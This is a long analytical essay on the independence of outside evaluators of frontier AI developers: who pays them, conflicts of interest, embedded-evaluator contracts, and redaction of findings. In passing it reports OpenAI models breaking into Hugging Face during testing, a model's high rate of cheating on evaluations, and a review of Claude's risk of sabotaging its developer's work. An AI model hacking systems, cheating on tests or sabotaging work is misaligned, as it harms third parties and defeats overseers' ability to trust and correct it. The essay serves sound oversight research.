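In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in a two-year experiment on 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

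About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers made these changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements soon after the audit.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

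The plants with the new audits then reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Presumably these plants expected the regulator to act once it had reliable reports. The average effect is modest, but it is on pollution itself, whereas the evidence that ranking AI developers improves their conduct mostly concerns what they write.

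The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The repeat measurements may have produced most of the effect. The evidence for a policy that copied only the random assignment would therefore be weaker. Gujarat's auditors already needed certification from the regulator, but this had not kept them honest.

### Shopping for a rating

The Gujarat auditors misreported what they measured. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, 2009) showed that published ratings can be too high even if every evaluator is honest and right on average. The paper studied the credit ratings that agencies give to bonds and other assets, which turned out to have been badly inflated before the 2008 financial crisis.

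In one model of asset ratings, the seller of an asset can see several agencies' ratings in private and publish only the best, and investors do not allow for this. The seller gains little by shopping around when the asset is simple, because the agencies more or less agree. Honest estimates of a complex asset differ widely, so the highest one overstates its quality. More competition between agencies makes the bias worse, because the seller has more ratings to choose from.

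If two unbiased evaluators score an AI model and the developer publishes the higher score, that score will be too high by about 0.56 standard deviations on average, as with the better of two equally good variants on Arena. In an example with invented figures, each extra point brings in $100,000 of sales and the second evaluation costs $300,000.

| Standard deviation of evaluators' errors | Average gain from a second score | Value of the gain | Worth buying? |
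|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.1 points | $113,000 | No |
| 10 points | 5.6 points | $564,000 | Yes |

AI models look more like the complex assets. METR got a score of 0.51 from a Claude model on research tasks where Anthropic got 0.21. When scores differ that much, a developer could gain a lot by choosing among evaluators, as long as it saw the results before deciding which to publish. Agreement on methods would reduce that gain even if developers could still choose.

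### Few developers and few evaluators

Unlike Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and a legal limit on what each could emit, AI has a handful of leading developers, not many more evaluators able to test their models thoroughly, and no settled standard for testing them. Officials are working on a standard. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* introduces a workshop report on how qualified and independent such evaluators should be. An international network of government institutes finished its first guidance in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

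Because there are few developers, each has more power over its evaluators. An evaluator with three developers as clients loses a third of its work if one leaves, while an auditor with 15 plants would lose about 7%. But journalists would ask why if Anthropic dropped METR after a harsh report, whereas few people notice when a dye factory changes its auditor.

Random assignment also works best when auditors are interchangeable. A test on biological weapons needs auditors who know biology, so they shouldn't be drawn from a pool that includes hacking specialists. Only two or three groups are really good at such tests, and choosing among them at random would change little. The White House's deadline of 31 December for hiring external auditors will probably make these specialists even scarcer.

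AI evaluations are also harder to check by repeating them. Two engineers taking readings at the same chimney should get similar results, but two AI evaluators can honestly disagree because they used different tools or allowed different numbers of attempts. Rerunning a sample of the same tasks with the same set-up would still catch careless or invented results, though it wouldn't reveal that the evaluator had chosen an easy test.

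### Who pays in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture, a very large company, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack Anthropic's models to look for weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards.

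Anthropic is paying for the work directly. It says that money from a common pool or from government would be better, but that neither source exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). That is a fair excuse for starting this way, but it becomes weaker over five years, because a company prepared to spend $1 billion could help set up a pool in that time.

Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which may matter more than its evaluation fees. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, the fees would be $200 million a year, compared with Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. A small nonprofit would find it much harder to walk away from such a contract. But Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so an alarming finding about Claude could raise awkward questions about Accenture's own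 work for clients.

Nonprofit evaluators can have other financial ties to developers, such as donations from the developers' employees. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests models and builds tools for overseeing them, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These donations came without conditions. Transluce had received no money from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations, though its policy allows them if Transluce discloses the payment.

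That 38% came from employees' own wealth rather than from the companies, and these donors may well want an organisation that looks for faults in AI to be strict, including with their employer. Even so, Transluce would have trouble replacing donors whose wealth depends partly on the companies it evaluates. The figure would also exclude a former employee who had kept valuable shares, because it counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave.

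Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropy as too unpredictable and too small to support the evaluations AI needs. Donors can also lose interest in a subject just as companies begin to need more testing.

Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so the institutes don't depend on developers' fees, but they still need permission to use the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that independence depends on who controls the computing power, data, money and access, as well as on the evaluator. Kenya, for example, took part in a joint test of AI agents by several countries' institutes through arrangements made for that exercise, and the public record does not show on what terms it could have continued alone.

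When a government evaluates models, political control can replace commercial control. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* warns that recent Supreme Court decisions will erode neutral technical oversight by American federal agencies. An administration that likes or dislikes a developer could then influence how its officials test that developer's models.

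### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard for their own independence. The forum has twelve member organisations. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded the forum and chairs it. AEF-1 requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must also publish and apply a conflict-of-interest policy, and disclose any conflicts that bear on a particular evaluation.

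In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum set out stricter terms for evaluators who work inside a developer, in an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Under the forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), AI developers may not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it. The evaluator may take a fee, but not one that depends on its findings. It should also have funding that stays secure even if its findings are unflattering.

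The forum published the letter on the same day that Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. Accenture is Anthropic's largest Claude Code customer, so it does not seem to meet the letter's condition on other business. Anthropic's own definition of independence, published in October, rules out owning shares in the developer or depending on it financially. Accenture might meet the financial part of that test because of its size, so it could count as independent under Anthropic's definition but not under the letter's.

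When an individual evaluator has something to gain, organisations mostly rely on recusal, meaning that the person stays out of the work. AEF-1's ban on control and the letter's ban on ownership don't cover these individual conflicts. Transluce bars people from evaluating a developer's models if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including one held through a spouse or dependant. For lesser conflicts, it may recuse the person or have colleagues examine their work more closely.

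### Joe Bak-Coleman's criticisms

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the funding of the forum's members. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, which in turn fund the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asked readers to imagine BP and Shell in place of the AI companies, with a charity between them and their inspectors.

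Bak-Coleman argues that independence depends on what a reasonable outsider would believe. He took this from METR's own policy, under which the test is whether a reasonable person who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He expected defenders to answer that some donors have put their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs, but he considers this beside the point under that test.

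Some people involved in the forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and was not reassured. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describes several gaps:

- **Employment.** AEF-1's checklist asks whether evaluators "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. That misses a pending job offer, a recent job or a recent consulting contract. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks its authors about the previous 48 months.
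- **Competitors.** The standard forbids control by the developer under test, but not by its rival. OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. AEF-1 would make Goodfire disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not stop the arrangement.
- **Donors.** A donor can have an undisclosed stake in the company that the evaluator is testing.
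- **Future access.** An evaluator may go easy on a developer in the hope of another invitation, and AEF-1 has no way to prevent this.

The employment gap has occurred in practice. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, published in November, included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. The checklist did not ask about job talks, but METR had told readers about them in disclosures that Bak-Coleman links to as his source. Bak-Coleman also writes that a researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and that the checklist in that report does not mention this.

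The forum could easily close this gap by asking about the previous four years and any job talks, and by keeping people in such talks off the evaluation. Evaluators would lose some of their best candidates, since people who have trained large models have mostly worked for the companies that build them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies and safety officials make this point in their defence. It is a good reason to hire former employees, but a less convincing reason to have them evaluate their old employer.

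Bak-Coleman's argument about donors is harder to either rebut or prove. He documents the connections, but they do not by themselves show that funding changed any finding. METR has published conclusions unfavorable to OpenAI and Anthropic, including the high rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders do not know what it might have published with other funders.

He is clearly right about future access. A disclosure form cannot record an invitation that a developer has not yet sent. Only a guarantee of continued access after a bad report could remove the worry, and a developer that gives one voluntarily can probably find a way to end it.

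### The attack on effective altruism

Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have singled out people at METR for ties both to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry that AI could cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and a lead outside investigator of the break-in was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended and that METR takes no money from the leading developers. The timing counters the charge that he was on the board during the investigation, but it doesn't show what anyone expected to happen afterwards.

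These complaints imply opposite biases. Someone with friends at Anthropic might be too kind to it, while someone who fears that AI will end the world might exaggerate whatever they find. A critic who makes both complaints can dismiss any result, good or bad.

Anton Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* predicted this attack when OpenAI's o1 was new. The same donors were paying for evaluators and for policy groups that wanted governments to require evaluations, so the groups appeared to be lobbying for their sister organisations' income. Leicht proposed that evaluators become ordinary businesses without a mission, hired by government institutes and civil society groups with no stake in the industry. That might satisfy people who distrust effective altruism, but only if developers were not the ones hiring, since a business depends on its customers at least as much as a charity depends on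 its donors.

The dispute also affects what a developer gains from using a well-known evaluator. METR's involvement may reassure a safety researcher but irritate an official who distrusts the movement. A company that mainly needed that official's approval might pick a firm such as Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that tests AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Axios that many evaluations take a "performance-only view of the world" and neglect questions such as how often a model writes insecure code. The official's preference could therefore affect which faults the developer learns about.

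### What each remedy would cost the developer

Most proposed remedies take away part of the developer's choice, and the developer's aims that suffer depend on which part is removed. The entries below are again predictions based on incentives.

| Remedy | Approval | Differentiation | Reputation | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Harder: no lenient or familiar evaluator | Little change | Loses the famous name but gains credibility | Worse if the evaluator lacks the right expertise |
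| Pooled funding | Somewhat harder: no fee with which to reward leniency | Little change | Better | Somewhat worse: the pool sets the priorities |
| Government testing | Less predictable, especially if the standard is secret | Worse if scores stay secret | Better where people trust the government | Depends on how much detail officials share |
| Accreditation | Slightly harder: excludes the weakest evaluators | Better if methods become uniform | Better | Little change |
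| Repeat measurements | Harder: lenient reports may come to light | Better: scores become more believable | Better for honest companies | Better |

Accreditation requires the least of developers, which may explain why it is easy to support. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend it alongside clear guidelines and help matching evaluators with companies. If accreditation made evaluators' methods more alike, developers would gain less from shopping around for an evaluator. But a developer could still pick the most lenient one on the approved list, and Gujarat's experience suggests some would. Rules can also leave out what matters. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

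Pooled funding means an evaluator's fee no longer depends on satisfying a single developer. Under Tech Policy Press' plan, the leading companies would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money. No single developer could then punish an evaluator by withholding a fee, but the developers might all prefer a fund that avoided certain questions, such as whether any of them should be training larger models. And if each company still chose its own evaluator, strict evaluators would still lose work.

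The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would take away the developer's choice of auditor as well. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors to them. This comes closest to the Gujarat arrangement, though in Gujarat the regulator required plants to be audited. A developer that expected a bad result could stay out, and few of its customers might notice.

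Government testing frustrates sales staff most when officials keep the results classified, as they do under the June order, because the company cannot advertise them. Engineers may find the testing more useful if officials explain what went wrong instead of just announcing a decision.

Some remedies are gentler. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't become too comfortable with one company. But each new team would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch, and that knowledge is much of what makes an embedded evaluator useful to engineers. Repeat measurements would avoid this problem, because the first team could stay while someone else reran part of its work. They are also the only remedy in the table that should help the developer's engineers, who need to know whether a reported fault is real.

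A developer could also choose and pay experts to help its engineers, but accept an evaluator from a neutral body for the results it shows to officials and customers. Each specialist would have to choose one of these jobs for any given model, since someone who advised on the repairs should not then certify them. Keeping the jobs separate may be the hardest part to arrange, because so few people can do either.

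## What the evaluator may see and publish

Even an independent evaluator needs a contract with the developer to test an unreleased model. The contract sets which models, records and staff the evaluator can access, and how much of its findings it can publish. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated such contracts after their chief executives had publicly outlined the terms.

### The September pledges

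The pledges followed news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so whatever its rivals did. According to the text SE Gyges quotes, the evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

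Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank can't send its supervisor away.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's summary, the companies that signed it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer could keep that pledge while giving evaluators much less access than Amodei had described.

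The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September also calls for evaluators to have the same access as the senior employees who assess similar risks inside the company, including private conversations with staff. Evaluators would have full editorial control and could speak directly to the company's board. The developer could redact a report only temporarily, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. It could not retaliate over an unflattering finding, for example with a lawsuit.

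OpenAI published its own principles four days later. They would give developers time to fix problems before an evaluator published them, and would let developers request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The letter's signatories also accepted some redaction, so the two sides mainly had to settle what a developer could remove and for how long.

### The October negotiations

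Two people who knew about the talks told Reuters that, until at least 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic said this account did not fit all of its work. Evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but it kept the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work. Accenture, which Anthropic had named as its first embedded evaluator only weeks earlier, seems to be one of the new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

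Stan also mentions a contract that Reuters saw. It apparently states that companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Those terms would be much looser than any that evaluators have described since.

The companies' aims explain their position in these talks. Promising openness immediately improved their reputations, and working with evaluators fulfilled a pledge to the White House. But an evaluator with an employee's access would see the methods that distinguish a company's models from its rivals', at a time when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The researchers who wanted to learn about faults had little at stake, because an evaluator can report everything to them privately.

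On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. Six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) put more emphasis on Anthropic's power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can remove the evidence for a conclusion without vetoing the conclusion itself.

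OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### The terms side by side

The table compares the letter with three of the arrangements. The entries for Anthropic and METR come partly from METR's November report on Anthropic's research. Those for Transluce come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

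| | The open letter | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff who assess similar risks | Employee-like, for six people | Selected models, training data and records, for six people over four months | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts, for six weeks |
| What the developer may remove or ask to remove | Only what would harm a few listed interests, and only for a time | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
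| Unfavourable findings | The evaluator decides | No veto over conclusions | OpenAI may not request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable | The evaluator decides, but may publish nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Whether the evaluator may reveal that the developer made cuts | Yes, as part of disclosing the terms | Yes, and whether findings depended on them | Yes, and how they affect the conclusions | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

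These terms are a clear improvement on those of a year earlier. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, evaluators had to get written approval before publishing their work. The agreement's terms were also confidential, so an evaluator might have needed permission even to explain why something was missing. Apollo Research now calls the right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to its agreement with OpenAI.

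The terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will at least publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member who takes part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had signed them voluntarily and picked credible partners. But he pointed out that OpenAI described them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that a fuller assessment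 should follow in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

The rule about internal-only models may be the most serious restriction in the table. If Transluce found behaviour like the Hugging Face break-in in a model that OpenAI used only internally, it could not tell the public. It would have to rely on the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete findings and can press the company to act. Customers and officials would not know to ask about the behaviour.

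If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes first to executives and, as a last resort, to the same committee. OpenAI describes the committee as independent, and it is more independent than the executives. But it is still part of OpenAI's governance, so no outsider decides whether a redaction was justified.

### Talking to staff

Employees can tell an evaluator which documents to ask for and which problems the documents leave out. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo allows Apollo's team to talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal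 Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. That would help an evaluator who knows whom to ask for, but it would be less useful to an engineer whose manager does not share their concern, because the company would learn about the conversation before it began.

The agreement also restricts how Apollo can use the answers. If an engineer mentions that a team switched off a safety monitor for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

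This rule gives a company the chance to correct a mistake before it appears in a report, which is fair because people misremember things and repeat office rumours. But it works best for facts with a written record. If the engineer's remark is about pressure to finish a test quickly, Apollo may find no document that proves it, and readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

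### How much a notice of redaction tells the reader

A reader who knows a developer removed something can at least be suspicious, as buyers can when they know a company is withholding a test result. How suspicious the reader should be depends on how often developers remove things for good reasons.

Suppose that 20% of reports contain damaging evidence, and that developers always remove it. Suppose they also remove genuine trade secrets from half of all reports. If cuts aren't disclosed, a reader has to assume a 20% chance that damaging evidence was removed from any given report. If every cut report carries a notice, the chance falls to zero for reports without a notice and rises to 33% for those with one (0.2 ÷ 0.6). But if developers remove trade secrets from 90% of reports, 92% of reports carry a notice, and a notice raises the chance only from 20% to 22% (0.2 ÷ 0.92).

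A description of each redaction is more useful. METR's heavily redacted November report included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information that Anthropic wanted to protect.

METR (2026) also judged redactions directly when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It received the original text and assessed Anthropic's redactions on four criteria, including their scope. This gives readers who trust METR some assurance that the company did not cut text merely to avoid embarrassment. But an evaluator that depends on the company for future access may find it awkward to publish such a judgement.

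### Work for the engineers and work for the public

Goodfire's task differs from those of the other three organisations. Its researchers, who specialise in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it works), will help to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to make its models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

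Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. That history would matter a great deal if Goodfire were vouching for OpenAI's safety to the public, but it matters less for debugging, because OpenAI's engineers can check for themselves whether Goodfire's advice works.

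This kind of evaluation works well for learning, because Goodfire can show the engineers every detail and nobody needs to argue about redactions. But OpenAI announced Goodfire alongside three organisations whose work is meant to inform outsiders, and called all four embedded assessors. A reader of the announcement might think that four independent bodies will report on OpenAI's safety.

METR's work for OpenAI falls in between. METR intends to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Engineers could use the results directly, and the public could learn how much OpenAI had overlooked if METR can publish enough of what it finds.

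### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A leading company spends billions working out how to train its models, and an evaluator with employee-like access might learn in a month what a competitor badly wants to know. Anthropic says its commercially sensitive information includes information about computing power and training. It described the cuts to METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

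Cuts made for that reason protect Anthropic's lead, but someone who cares only about safety could also accept them. If a report showed every developer how to speed up AI research, dangerous capabilities might arrive sooner everywhere. Outsiders can't tell whether its lead or safety mattered more to Anthropic, since both motives lead to the same cuts.

Evaluators can also remember one company's secrets and take them to another. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and people who can evaluate the most advanced models can often get jobs building them. The companies discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's published protocols include cooling-off periods. A ban on simultaneous work seems reasonable for individuals. Applied to whole organisations, it would limit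 how companies could use the few that can do the work, and it would prevent anyone from comparing two companies from the inside. Constant observation would do more harm to the evaluation, since staff are unlikely to speak frankly about a manager while a colleague is watching.

Some findings would also help attackers. If an evaluator immediately published a way around a model's safeguards, anyone could use it, so a delay while the company fixes the problem protects the public. For the same reason, researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give its makers time to fix them before publishing. A fixed deadline gives the company a reason to hurry, since without one it could postpone publication by leaving the problem unfixed.

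### When the facts about risk are the secrets

A person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property. METR's work on Anthropic's research is an example of this overlap.

If AI systems help build better AI systems, progress could accelerate beyond Anthropic's ability to control it. Outsiders therefore want to know how much Anthropic's models already speed up its research. Rivals want to know this too, but they would be even more interested in which uses of the models cause the speedup.

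In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version that METR could read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still wrote that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

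Anthropic's public sentence fairly stated its best estimate but left out the doubt. The public learned about the doubt because an outsider had read both versions and could describe the difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So Anthropic did let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion.

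METR could not publish most of the evidence. It says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were uncertain how to interpret it as a whole. Other scientists might have reached different conclusions, but they cannot examine the redacted evidence.

### Protecting both sides' secrets

Technology can reduce some of these conflicts. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* explores cryptographic and hardware methods that would protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests. A developer might load its model, and an evaluator its questions, into a sealed part of a processor that neither can read. Only the agreed result, such as a score, would come out.

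This would suit a held-out test with a clear scoring rule. It would be much less useful to an embedded evaluator, who needs to read documents, follow up odd results and ask people what they meant. The evaluator can't do that without learning things the company would prefer to keep private.

For this kind of work, the contract offers more promising protections. It can provide for the full report to go to a smaller audience, as Transluce will do with the board committee, or it can let confidentiality expire. In one contract excerpt that OpenAI published in 2025, information stopped being confidential after two years, except for trade secrets. But two years is a long time in AI, and the exception could cover most of the information in dispute. The letter's time-limited redactions would go further, because they would also apply to intellectual property.

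### Whether trusted judgement is enough

Even with such protections, an evaluator will often have to say that a model seems safe for reasons it can't reveal. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls this "evidence-laundering" in a post on LessWrong, though he does not mean it as a criticism. He uses the term for reports whose conclusions depend on facts they do not state, not for reports that state their facts and leave readers to trust only that the evaluator isn't lying about them.

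Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face break-in investigation at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. In a settled field, such as accounting, an expert can check a company's claims against known standards and report the result. Cotra thinks research on losing control of AI is nowhere near that settled. Companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and there is no settled method for measuring the risk. An evaluator's verdict therefore depends on difficult scientific judgements, which other scientists should be able to examine.

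She expects three benefits from publishing the evidence. Companies could copy one another's safety practices, which is hard now because sharing details privately with competitors raises legal and social problems. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate over standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly one.

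Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. An outsider can repeat a test only if the evaluator has published enough detail about it.

Cotra accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything. The report on the Hugging Face break-in explained METR's methods but did not include its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. Readers of the November report on Anthropic could not do this.

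The main objection is that developers may respond by showing evaluators less. The problem is already visible in the first of Cotra's benefits, since competitors learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish. Shlegeris argues that a report that makes it easy to rank companies puts pressure on the worst to improve, but also gives companies more to lose by sharing private information, because rivals may use a candid company's disclosures in their own advertising. He notes that METR deliberately made comparison between companies very hard in its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, and did not say which company some of the facts came from.

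An evaluator could try to punish secrecy by assuming the worst about whatever a company won't show. Shlegeris writes that AI Lab Watch, a site that graded developers, gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little. Some Google DeepMind staff said this made the site less credible. If the evaluator makes its best guess instead, a company with unusually bad practices benefits from hiding them.

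Shlegeris and Cotra also disagree about what outsiders should mainly do. Cotra wants evaluators to produce new evidence by forming and testing hypotheses about risk. Shlegeris suspects that developers should supply most of the relevant facts and that outsiders should mainly analyse them. His approach depends more on developers' willingness to share, because outsiders can analyse only the facts they have. An evaluator that can run its own experiments, as Cotra wants, has its own findings to publish, although a contract may still class them as confidential.

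Whether an evaluator needs fuller access or more freedom to publish depends on the decision the evaluation informs. An official who has to decide this week whether a model is too dangerous to release needs a competent person who has seen everything, even if that person can't explain all the reasons in public. People writing standards for the whole industry need evidence that they can compare and argue about. A company can often help them by publishing how its safeguards failed and what it changed, without revealing how it trains its models. Because evaluation methods are so unsettled, people have little basis yet for trusting an evaluator's judgement except the evaluator's published work, and each large redaction makes that trust harder to build.
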